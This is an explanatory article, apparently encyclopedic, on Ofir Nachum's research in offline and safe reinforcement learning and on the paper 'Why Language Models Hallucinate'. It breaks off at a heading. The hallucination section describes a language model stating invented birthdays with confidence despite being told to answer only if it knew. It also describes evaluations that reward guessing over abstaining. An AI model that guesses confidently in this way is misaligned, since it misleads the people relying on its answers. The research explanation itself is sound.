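# Ofir Nachum on safe reinforcement learning and why language models hallucinate

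## Nachum's career and research on learning from recorded data

Ofir Nachum is a machine learning researcher at OpenAI who previously spent several years at Google Brain, a deep learning research group. Most of Nachum's published work is on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Much of it deals with cases where trials are costly or risky and the agent has to learn from a record of trials that someone or something else carried out. Nachum has also co-written papers on keeping a learning agent within a safety limit and on why language models state falsehoods with confidence.

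According to a third-party career profile on The Org, Ofir Nachum has a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from MIT and previously worked at the trading firms Jump Trading and Five Rings Capital and the question-and-answer site Quora. In an interview with the conference organiser RE-WORK, Nachum traced a serious interest in machine learning to Quora's recommendation system. Nachum was then a research resident at Google Brain, working on a method that makes an agent explore more in areas of high reward. A 2016 preprint on that method is the earliest entry on Nachum's page in the computer science bibliography dblp, which lists 54 conference papers by 2024, all co-authored.

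Nachum moved to OpenAI some time after March 2023, when a survey discussed below still listed Nachum in Google Research's Brain Team. The Org lists Nachum's title at OpenAI as "Researcher" but gives no start date.

### Policies, rewards and off-policy data

A machine with two states, idle and working, can illustrate the vocabulary. At each step, an agent either leaves the machine alone or switches it to the other state. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the machine working. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The sensible policy is to switch the machine when it is idle and leave it alone when it is working.

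Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, say 0.9. The value function gives the expected total discounted reward from a state onward under a given policy. Under the sensible policy, the value of the working state is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The idle state gives no reward for one step and then leads to the working state, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Now suppose nobody has ever run the sensible policy, and the only data is a log of 100 steps in which an operator chose each action by tossing a coin. The log happens to contain 25 steps of each combination of state and action. It is off-policy data for judging or training the sensible policy, because a different policy generated it. The average reward in the log is 0.5, although the sensible policy would earn 1 at every step after the first. The goal of offline reinforcement learning is to learn a good policy from a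 fixed log like this one, without any new trials.

Language models also start by learning from recorded data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training then adapts the model to its use, for example through further training on dialogues and reinforcement learning from human ratings of its answers.

### Old experience that no longer fits

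A mismatch between policy and data can arise even inside a single agent. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits control between a higher-level policy, which sets goals, and a lower-level policy, which moves the body. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called HIRO and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant".

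Every few steps, HIRO's higher-level policy observes the current state s and outputs a goal g, a desired change in the robot's position and joints. The lower-level policy then earns more reward the closer it brings the robot to the state s + g. As the robot moves, a fixed rule subtracts the movement from the goal so the target stays in the same place. The higher-level policy collects the reward for the task itself, such as reaching the end of a maze.

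Both policies learn from stored experience, because reusing old trials takes much less effort than running new ones. But the higher-level policy's stored experience becomes outdated as the lower-level policy improves. Early in training, for example, the goal might be "two units left", but a poorly trained lower-level policy moves the robot one unit forward. The stored experience then pairs the goal "left" with a forward movement. A few thousand updates later, the same goal does move the robot left, so the higher-level policy learns something false from the old pairing.

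HIRO keeps the recorded actions and outcome but changes the goal. It looks for a goal that would make the current lower-level policy take the recorded actions, which in the example would be something like "one unit forward". An exact search would take a lot of computation, so the method compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change of state that occurred, and eight random variations around that change. It keeps the candidate that makes the recorded actions most probable.

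After ten million steps of training, the best HIRO policies succeeded in 99% of attempts on a maze, 92% on a task that required pushing a block out of the way, and 66% on one that required pushing a block into a chasm to serve as a bridge. Most rival methods scored at or near zero on all three. The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because the official code for the closest rival, FeUdal Networks, was not public and Nachum and colleagues had to rebuild its main ideas inside their own system. When they tested HIRO without relabelling, the agent still did quite well on the easier tasks, and relabelling mattered mainly on the two block-pushing ones. On a simpler apple-gathering task, training the lower-level policy first and then freezing it beat HIRO, which Nachum and colleagues took as a sign that relabelling is imperfect. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning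 via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later compared relabelling methods on an ant maze and found that relabelling speeds up learning and that HIRO's method outperforms one based on hindsight.

HIRO expressed its goals in terms of the raw state. In a follow-up, *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) studied how an agent could learn a better mapping from observations to goals. They measured a mapping by how much reward the best possible hierarchical policy loses by using it, derived bounds on that loss, and turned the bounds into training objectives. These objectives produced better policies than existing methods on several simulated control tasks.

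### Judging a policy from another policy's log

HIRO could correct its data by relabelling because its lower-level policy was known and could be queried. Logs from a hospital or a recommendation service seldom allow this, because several policies may have produced them and those policies may be unknown. The textbook method for estimating a new policy's reward from a log is importance sampling. For each recorded sequence of steps, it divides the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, multiplies these ratios along the sequence, and weights the sequence's total reward by the product.

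In the two-state machine, each ratio is 2 when the coin picked the sensible action and 0 otherwise. Over 20 steps, about one sequence in a million matches the sensible policy at every step. That sequence gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and every other sequence gets zero. The estimate is right on average, but its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it is useless for any log of realistic size. Researchers call this problem the curse of horizon.

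Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, avoid the product by weighting single steps according to how often each policy visits them. (Nachum and Yinlam Chow contributed equally to the paper.) Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that the new policy π spends taking action a in state s, and d^D(s, a) the share of that combination in the log. The policy's average reward per step is then

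ρ(π) = E_D[ w(s, a) · r ], where w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

and E_D stands for the average over the logged steps.

The machine starts in the idle state. The sensible policy spends 1 − γ = 0.1 of its discounted time flipping an idle machine and 0.9 leaving a working one alone. Each combination of state and action makes up 0.25 of the log, so the ratios are 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 and 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6, with zero for the two combinations the sensible policy never produces. Only the 25 steps that left a working machine alone have both a reward and a positive ratio. They contribute 25 × 3.6 = 90, and dividing by 100 steps gives 0.9. The value function gives the same result, since the idle state's value is 9 and 9 × (1 − γ) = 0.9.

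The hard part is finding w when nobody has any samples from the new policy. DualDICE gets there in two moves. For positive m, the expression ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. Applied to every combination of state and action, with m = d^D and n = d^π, this means that minimising ½E_D[x²] − E_π[x] gives exactly the ratio w. The second term is still an average over the new policy's visits, which the log does not contain. So the second move writes x as the difference between a function ν at one step and its discounted expectation at the next: x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π would take there. Summed along the new policy's path, each subtracted term cancels against the following step, and only the start survives. The objective becomes

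minimise over ν: ½ E_D[ (ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)])² ] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

where s₀ is a starting state and a₀ the action π takes in it. Everything here is computable from the log, a sample of starting states and the policy under study. For the machine, the solution has ν = 36 for leaving a working machine alone and 32.8 for flipping an idle one. The differences are 36 − 0.9 × 36 = 3.6 and 32.8 − 0.9 × 36 = 0.4, the same ratios as before.

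The objective squares an expectation, and in a random environment a single sampled next state gives a biased estimate of that square. DualDICE therefore adds a second function and trains it against the first in a minimax problem. At the solution, the second function equals the ratio.

The method works only if the log contains every combination the new policy would visit, and no mathematical technique can remove that requirement. In a small taxi-driving problem that can be solved exactly, Nachum and colleagues found that DualDICE performed about as well as an earlier method of estimating the ratio. On two control tasks with neural networks, balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm, DualDICE stayed close to the true reward. The earlier method was unstable, especially when it had to estimate the logging policy. All of these tests were simulations, and Nachum and colleagues left real logs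 to future work.

Several papers extended the approach, and dblp lists Nachum as an author of each. AlgaeDICE (2019) trains a policy from arbitrary logged experience, whereas DualDICE only evaluates one. CoinDICE (2020) puts confidence intervals around the estimates, and *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (2020) puts this family of estimators into a common mathematical form. The bibliography also lists the two papers with Chow and others that use Lyapunov functions to keep a learning agent within a safety limit.

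### Learning a new policy without new trials

Training a policy from a fixed log carries a risk that evaluating a given policy does not. The agent estimates the value of actions that the log does not contain. Some of those estimates are too high by chance, and training steers the policy towards the overestimated actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would discover the mistake by trying those actions, but an agent learning from a fixed log cannot try them.

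By 2019 several groups had proposed remedies that hold the new policy close to the behaviour policy, the one that produced the log. Each remedy came with its own collection of refinements. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a common framework, BRAC, to find out which refinements were doing the work; Yifan Wu, the first author, was then an intern at Google Brain. In BRAC the policy maximises

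E[Q(s, a)] − α · D(π, π_b)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, π_b is the behaviour policy, D measures how far the two policies' choices of action differ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A variant also subtracts the penalty inside the value function, so that the agent counts future straying as a cost.

Wu and colleagues compared the options on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million steps for each. Most of the refinements turned out not to matter much:

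- A fixed α did slightly better than one that adjusts itself during training.
- Two value estimates were clearly safer than one, but four added little, and taking the smaller of two worked about as well as the elaborate mixtures in earlier methods.
- Putting the penalty in the value function was slightly better than penalising the policy alone.
- No measure of difference D was consistently ahead of the others.

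The learning rate and the strength of the penalty mattered more than any of these choices. In one case, settings tuned for one measure of difference made another look worse than it was. This is a problem for offline learning, because Wu and colleagues chose their settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which an offline learner cannot do. They found that the agent's own value estimates were a poor guide to real performance. A good estimator of the DualDICE kind would solve the problem, but the paper says research on such estimators has had limited success on complex control tasks.

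BRAC's framework was still in use in 2023, when *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* described the choices as a penalty on the policy or on the value estimate. The paper's minimalist option is a method that only adds one imitation term to the policy's objective.

### A benchmark for offline learning

The BRAC study also found that the usual test datasets could not separate simple methods from sophisticated ones. Nearly all of those datasets came from partly trained agents, whose data are tidier than data from human operators or years of traffic logs. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) assembled a harder collection. It includes a ball and an ant moving through mazes, a simulated hand with 24 joints that opens doors and hammers nails, a robot arm in a kitchen, and cars in traffic. The data come from hand-written controllers, human demonstrations (only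 25 per task for the hand) and mixtures of good and bad policies. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert.

A recurring test is stitching, the paper's term for combining parts of different recorded trajectories. A log may contain trips from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C. A good learner should be able to join the two trips to get from A to C, which it cannot do by imitating whole trajectories.

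The offline methods available in 2020 did well on the kind of data their inventors had used and struggled on other kinds. Most failed on the largest maze, even in the simple version with a ball. When a dataset mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, most methods did no better than on the mediocre data alone. On several tasks with rare rewards, however, offline methods beat an agent that could run its own trials, apparently because the recorded data already contained successes that such an agent seldom finds.

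Fu and colleagues, including Nachum, chose simulators over real-world logs because estimating a policy's reward from a log was "not yet reliable enough". They wrote this a year after DualDICE, which suggests that the theory was still far from everyday use.

D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, according to Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Minari* describes a library of shared datasets. New work such as *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also uses D4RL's walking and running tasks. But the original datasets depend on simulator versions that nobody maintains, so Younis and colleagues regenerated the tasks on current software and ran six standard algorithms on them.

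Their scores suggest which parts of the benchmark can still distinguish between methods. On the smallest ant maze, plain imitation of the log reaches 97.7, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On one of the large mazes, imitation gets 20.0 and the best offline method 86.7, so stitching is now feasible there, but on a more varied dataset for the same maze size the best score is only 26.7. Learning from a handful of human demonstrations remains very hard on some tasks, and no method scores above 1.5 at picking up and moving a ball. These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each training run, which can't be identified without the simulator. In 2019 the BRAC paper raised the problem of choosing settings without new trials, and that problem is still present in how researchers report results.

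### From logs of trials to text from the internet

All of this work assumes a log of actions and rewards for the task at hand, and such logs are small compared with the text and video on the internet. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) surveyed attempts to combine reinforcement learning with foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, pretrained on broad data. Its premise was that foundation models have general knowledge but little practice at acting over many steps, while reinforcement learning has methods for acting but usually learns each task from scratch.

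In the survey, Yang and colleagues described familiar uses of language models in terms of policies and rewards. In a dialogue, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's next reply, and the reward can come from human ratings. When a model uses a search engine or a calculator, the tool's output is the next observation. Yang and colleagues noted that existing work taught models to use tools through examples or prompts, but not through trial and error. They proposed treating search engines, databases and compilers as training environments, since software can supply huge numbers of trials at little cost.

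Another open problem was the gap between kinds of data. For example, a video of someone cutting an apple shows neither the motor commands nor a reward. The survey suggested labelling such data afterwards, and logging people's keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents that navigate the web.

Later work took up parts of this list. According to dblp, Nachum's next papers include one on web navigation with foundation models and one on pretraining a model to learn new reinforcement learning tasks from context. Minari's collection now has four datasets of human web navigation alongside its robot and maze datasets. Those four are a small start on the logging proposal, compared with 170 datasets for a single family of simple grid worlds.

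The survey also listed hallucinated facts among the failures of dialogue models, and described them as unsurprising when a model's feedback had never covered factual accuracy. It suggested using automatic feedback from tools, which should scale better than human ratings of each desired property. Two years later, Nachum wrote about hallucination again in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang.

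## Safe reinforcement learning with Lyapunov functions

Learning from a fixed log avoids new trials, but many agents have to learn by acting, and some of their mistakes do damage. A robot may hit a wall many times before it finds a good route. In 2018 and 2019, Nachum co-wrote two papers on keeping an agent within a safety limit during and after training. Yinlam Chow was the first author of both. Edgar Duenez-Guzman and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh also worked on both, and Aleksandra Faust joined for the second.

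### A cap on the total safety cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a constrained Markov decision process, a standard description of a decision problem with two separate totals. Each step has an ordinary cost, such as time or fuel, and a safety cost d(s) that depends on the state s. For a policy π, let C_π(s) be the expected total of the ordinary cost from state s to the end of the episode, and D_π(s) the expected total of the safety cost. With a starting state s₀ and a cap d₀, the problem is

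minimise C_π(s₀) subject to D_π(s₀) ≤ d₀

The safety cost might be 1 for every step in a hazardous area, so that the cap limits the expected number of such steps. The cap can also limit the probability of ever entering the area. To do this, the designer adds a flag to the state that records whether the agent has been there before, and assigns a cost of 1 to the first entry only. A cap of 0.01 then limits the probability of entering to 1%.

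Linear programming solves the problem exactly when there are few states and the agent knows how its actions change them. In other cases, the usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on safety cost and looks for a balance point of

C_π(s₀) + λ (D_π(s₀) − d₀)

Training adjusts the policy to make this expression smaller and the Lagrange multiplier to make it larger, so the multiplier rises while the policy is over the cap and falls while it is under. When the two converge, the policy meets the cap. Before then, the multiplier may be too low, and the agent runs an unsafe policy until the multiplier has risen enough. Starting with a high multiplier reduces this risk but makes the agent overcautious. The method is therefore safe only at convergence, which is little help for a physical robot that has to run every intermediate policy.

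### From a global cap to a rule for each state

The cap applies to a whole episode, but the agent chooses its actions one state at a time. Chow and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to connect the cap to these individual choices. In control theory, this is a quantity like energy that never rises as a system runs. Engineers use it to prove, without tracing every possible path, that the system settles down. Here the function L(s) serves as a safety budget, an upper bound on the safety cost still to come from state s.

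The method needs a baseline policy that already respects the cap. A non-negative function L is a Lyapunov function for that baseline if it meets three conditions:

- At the start, L(s₀) ≤ d₀.
- At the end of the episode, L = 0.
- In every other state, L(s) ≥ d(s) + E[L(s′)], where s′ is the next state under the baseline policy.

Now take a different policy π and suppose that it also satisfies the third condition in every state, with s′ as the next state under π. Applying the condition to the first state, then the second, and so on gives

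L(s₀) ≥ d(s₀) + E[L(s₁)] ≥ d(s₀) + E[d(s₁)] + E[L(s₂)] ≥ … ≥ D_π(s₀)

The last L term disappears because L is zero at the end. Since L(s₀) is at most d₀, a policy that passes the test in each state has an expected safety cost of at most d₀, the global cap.

### Spreading the unused budget

The simplest Lyapunov function is the baseline's own expected safety cost. It is too strict to be of much use, because it forbids any choice that is riskier than the baseline's, even if the baseline uses only a fraction of the cap. Chow and colleagues add some slack ε to every step, so that L(s) becomes the expected total of d + ε from s onward under the baseline. The largest constant slack that fits under the cap is

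ε = (d₀ − D_B(s₀)) / E[T]

where D_B(s₀) is the baseline's expected safety cost and E[T] its expected number of steps.

Suppose a robot's expected safety cost is capped at 5, and its baseline route has an expected safety cost of 1 and takes 40 steps. The slack is (5 − 1) / 40 = 0.1 per step, and L(s₀) = 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, which equals the cap. The third condition now reduces to requiring that, in each state, the new policy's expected L at the next state exceed the baseline's by at most 0.1. If a shortcut that the baseline never takes raises the expected L by 0.5, the new policy may take it with probability at most 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

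The 0.5 accounts for saved time, because L includes the slack for the steps still to come. A shortcut that adds 1.5 to the safety cost but saves ten steps also comes to 1.5 − 10 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The slack can also vary between states. Chow and colleagues consider the slack with the largest sum over all states and find that it goes entirely to the state the baseline visits least. If the robot passes through that state once in ten episodes, the slack there is 4 / 0.1 = 40, and it is zero in every other state. Their learning algorithms use the constant slack, which is easier to estimate.

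Either version keeps the agent under the cap, but the permitted policies may not include the best safe one. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable Lyapunov function does leave room for it if the baseline is close enough to the optimum. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify, since it requires an estimate of the distance to a policy that nobody has found yet. The condition is also very strict. Part of it requires that the two policies' action probabilities in any state differ by no more than

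(d₀ − D_B(s₀)) / (2 T² d_max)

where T is the maximum episode length, d_max is the highest safety cost of a single step, and the difference is the total probability that moves from some actions to others. With a maximum of 40 steps and a safety cost of at most 1 per step, the robot's limit is 4 / 3,200, or about an eighth of a percentage point. The theorem establishes a link between capped problems and ordinary dynamic programming, but a baseline that meets the condition would hardly need improving. The case for the algorithms' performance therefore rests on experiments.

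### Safe versions of standard algorithms

Safe policy iteration repeats two steps. It first recomputes the Lyapunov function with the current policy as the baseline. Then, in each state, it chooses the action probabilities with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy the Lyapunov condition. The second step is a small linear program in each state, because the cost and the condition are both linear in the probabilities. If the robot's new policy has a safety cost of 3 and takes 32 steps, the next round's slack is 2 / 32, or about 0.06.

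Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy respects the cap, every later one does too, and that the ordinary cost never rises from one policy to the next. With an extra smoothing term in each step, the policies also converge, though possibly not to the best one. Safe value iteration updates its cost estimates once per round instead of fully evaluating each policy. It has the safety and convergence guarantees but no proof of steady improvement.

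Both algorithms assume that the agent knows how the environment behaves. Safe DQN and safe DPI do not, and instead train neural networks on stored off-policy data. Separate networks estimate the ordinary cost, the safety cost and the number of steps remaining. The estimates of safety cost and remaining steps are enough to calculate the slack and the Lyapunov function. Each algorithm then solves the linear program for a batch of states and trains a policy network to imitate the solutions. Safe DQN learns the cost of the best permitted action, while safe DPI first estimates the cost of the current policy and then improves it. The safety guarantee now depends on how accurate the networks are.

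### Tests on a grid

In the test problem, an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid in as few moves as possible, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. Each step on an obstacle counted as 1 toward a safety limit of 5, and each run lasted at most 200 steps. Obstacles normally covered 30% of the grid, but in the planning comparison Chow and colleagues varied the density from 0 to 50%. They averaged the results over 20 trials.

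In the planning comparison, every method used a known model of the environment. Two of the rival methods replace the cap with a surrogate, a stricter condition that is easier to handle. The step-wise surrogate divides the cap evenly over the maximum number of steps, which here allows an expected safety cost of only 5 / 200 = 0.025 per step. Both surrogate methods were safe but hardly improved on the cautious starting policy. The Lagrangian method came close to the optimum at most obstacle densities but began to exceed the cap as density increased.

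Safe policy iteration stayed within the cap and performed well at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also stayed within the cap and was near-optimal with few obstacles, but it performed worse as the density increased, which Chow and colleagues attributed to numerical instability.

An exact linear program (the "dual" method) finds the true optimum, but it is slow. On a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells, it took more than 9,500 seconds, compared with roughly 1,500 for safe policy iteration (about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each) and about 5,000 for safe value iteration.

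In the learning tests, the agent did not know the environment and observed either its position or an image of the whole grid. Safe DQN and safe DPI reached good returns, sometimes close to those of the same algorithms without a cap. The Lagrangian method often earned less and was more likely to exceed the cap during training, even after an extensive search for the best Lagrange multiplier. All the agents started from a randomised policy that was not known to be safe, so the tests do not show safety from the first trial onward. Once the Lyapunov methods had found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe.

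### Continuous actions

A robot's actions are often continuous quantities such as speeds and forces, so a linear program over a list of actions no longer works. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) adapt the method to policy gradient algorithms, which directly adjust the parameters of a policy network. They offer two ways to enforce the Lyapunov condition.

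The first, θ-projection, restricts the change in the network's parameters θ. Each update reduces the expected cost as far as a linear approximation of the Lyapunov condition allows. Enforcing a separate condition for every state would be unmanageable, so the algorithm averages the conditions over sampled states. This gives up part of the original idea, since slack in one state can now offset an excess in another. Chow and colleagues show that the averaged condition is equivalent to the one in constrained policy optimization (CPO), a rival method that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. CPO also uses a line search to shorten updates that go too far.

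The second, a-projection, leaves the network free to propose any action a and corrects the proposal in a final "safety layer". If a_B is the baseline's action and g measures how fast the expected safety cost rises as the action changes, the layer outputs the closest action to the proposal that satisfies

g · (a − a_B) ≤ ε

For example, suppose the baseline speed is 1.0, each extra unit of speed adds 0.4 to the expected safety cost, and the slack is 0.1. The highest permitted speed is 1.0 + 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25, so the layer reduces a proposed speed of 1.5 to 1.25. With a single cap, the correction has a simple formula, and gradients can pass through it during training like any other layer.

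Both projections work with DDPG, which reuses old experience, and with PPO, which learns from fresh trials of the current policy. Chow and colleagues tested all four combinations on simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each:

| Task | What adds 1 to the safety cost | Steps per episode | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | a step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | a step outside a central strip | 65 | 7 |
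| Point-Gather | collecting a bomb | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant-Gather | collecting a bomb | up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

The Lyapunov methods soon brought the safety cost below the cap and kept it there. Plain DDPG and PPO exceeded the cap, and the Lagrangian method's safety cost fluctuated around it. Correcting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than restricting parameters. The DDPG versions tended to learn faster, while the PPO versions controlled the safety cost more tightly.

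In one case, Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned significantly more reward than the Lyapunov methods, although it exceeded the cap more often. With PPO on the same task, the two approaches were about equal.

The comparison with CPO is weaker than it looks because Chow and colleagues did not run the original algorithm. They substituted their own PPO version of θ-projection, which omits the line search. The Ant-Gather cap of 10 for DDPG is also puzzling, since each episode starts with only 8 bombs and the cap has no effect unless bombs reappear.

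A more realistic task was to steer a simulated robot to a goal 5 to 10 metres away using noisy distance sensors. The safety cost measured the robot's speed in collisions, so the robot could touch a wall but not hit it hard. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the collision limit more often than the others, and their advantage persisted in a larger building. But every method's average safety cost ended above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors, randomness in the task and a limit they considered too strict.

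They then put one of the trained policies on a real Fetch robot in an office. The robot drove 500 metres in total, through narrow corridors and around people, and avoided the obstacles. It wobbled more than in simulation, and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear way through. The test used a finished policy, so it gives little evidence about safety during training on a real machine.

### Conditions behind the guarantee

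The guarantee depends on starting from a safe baseline, which someone has to supply. An agent could first learn one by minimising the safety cost alone, but without a model of the environment it would have to learn by trial and error, with nothing to enforce the cap. A baseline that uses up the whole cap helps little, since it leaves no slack.

Errors in estimating the baseline's safety cost directly affect the slack. If the robot's baseline has a true safety cost of 3 but the network estimates 1, the algorithm distributes 4 units of slack when only 2 exist, and the next policy's true cost can reach 7. The 2019 paper suggests two safeguards. When a policy exceeds the cap, the algorithm can set aside its main objective and reduce only the safety cost until the policy is back under the cap. The designer can also set a tighter cap than necessary to leave a margin for error.

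Tuning is also a practical problem. In the 2019 simulations, Chow and colleagues tried many settings for each method and reported the best ones. On a physical robot, each of those training runs would carry risk.

Even with perfect estimates, the cap holds only on average. A policy with no safety cost in 95 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other five averages 5, so it satisfies a cap of 5. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that such a cap is weaker than a rule that must hold at every step. Limiting the probability of ever entering a hazardous area, as described above, partly fixes this, but the agent can still enter occasionally.

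The designer has to define the safety cost and choose its cap. The HalfCheetah cap allows the robot to break its speed limit in a quarter of its steps, which is fine for a benchmark but not for a machine near people. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a loose cost function may fail to keep the agent safe, while an overly strict one can ruin its performance. A Lyapunov function limits only the cost the designer provides, so it doesn't protect against hazards left out of that cost.

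### Later methods

Much of the newer work that Kushwaha and Biron review uses barrier functions, which define a safe region and a condition for staying inside it. A typical method takes the agent's proposed action and makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. This resembles the safety layer of 2019, but it keeps the agent inside the region at every step instead of limiting an average total. It usually requires a model of how the system moves, and sometimes no available action satisfies the condition. Since 2022 the most active area has been combining barrier functions with Lyapunov functions, which usually serve their traditional purpose of keeping a system stable.

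The review still lists several weaknesses of the two Chow papers as open problems. Many provably safe methods need a safe policy to start from. Learned Lyapunov functions can fail in situations that differ from the training data, and strict conditions can make an agent too cautious or leave it without a permitted action. Correcting actions can also distort learning, because the agent no longer carries out the action its network output.

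The review does not rank the methods, because the studies use different tasks, safety limits and measures of success. It reports that learned safety functions have worked on benchmark tasks with about 50 to 100 state variables, but one common way of formally verifying them typically handles at most 12. Most of the methods assume that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, which a robot with a limited field of view cannot do.

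## Why pretraining produces false statements

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a language model states with confidence. A model may produce them by doing what its training rewards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

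The preprint is dated 4 September 2025. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), on 22 April 2026. Kalai, Nachum and Edwin Zhang wrote the paper at OpenAI with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. In both versions, they argue that pretraining creates a tendency to hallucinate and that tests that reward guessing then help preserve it. The *Nature* version adds experiments on the second point. One of the theorems, on facts that appear only once in the training data, extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala.

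### Generating answers and checking them

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false statements, since these would be an obvious source of false output. Showing that pretraining still leads to errors requires an argument, because some models never err. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that repeats random passages of its training text. But both are poor models of the text as a whole, and pretraining aims to produce a good one.

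The proof starts from a finite set of plausible responses, split into valid responses V and errors E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text comes from a source that produces each response x with probability p(x) and never produces an error. The pretrained model, or base model, produces x with probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the responses in E.

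The same model can also serve as a classifier. Suppose someone draws test responses, half of them from the source and half at random from E, and wants to know which are valid. The classifier accepts a response if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this task is-it-valid classification. If err_iiv is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong, then

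err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the source's text that does.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must generate that error with probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

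The other mistake is to reject a valid response. Let p(B) be the share of the source's text that falls below the cut-off. Half the test comes from the source, so these rejections add p(B)/2 to err_iiv, or p(B) to 2·err_iiv. The model's own output falls below the cut-off with probability at least p(B) − δ. Valid responses account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

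A more general version, for many questions, replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any question.

### A worked case with birthdays

If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a question about it has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the source of that text gives the right date 80% of the time and abstains otherwise, a model that has learned this pattern but not the dates will abstain 20% of the time and guess evenly among all 365 dates the other 80%.

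Each date then has a probability of 0.8 / 365, or about 0.0022, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, or about 0.0027. The classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Right dates make up 80% of the valid half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.4. The theorem gives

err ≥ 2 × 0.4 − 2/364 − δ ≈ 0.79 − δ

δ is zero in this example because "I don't know" is the only response above the cut-off, and both the source and the model produce it 20% of the time. The model's true error rate is 0.8 × 364/365, or just under 0.80, so the bound is almost exact.

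A model that always abstains would also reject every date and have a misclassification rate of 0.4. But all of its output lies above the cut-off, compared with 20% of the source's text, so its δ is 0.8 and the bound falls below zero. A model that can't distinguish true dates from false ones can avoid errors only by being badly calibrated.

### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The theorem requires much less than this, since δ compares the model with its source at a single cut-off. An uninformative model that gives every response the same probability also has a δ of zero.

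Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over text from the source. One way to adjust the model is to multiply the probability of every response above the cut-off by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the model's share of probability above the cut-off minus the source's share, and the size of that slope is δ. If the slope isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss. For a model that abstains 99% of the time on the missing birthdays, the slope is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so pretraining would make it abstain less and name more dates.

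Kalai and colleagues expect errors from any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time, provided the model is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment. Their argument concerns the loss on the source's text in general, so a model that overfits its training sample can still be miscalibrated.

As evidence, the preprint reproduces OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The charts cover four-option multiple-choice questions, so they support the claim about δ only indirectly.

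### Facts that appear only once

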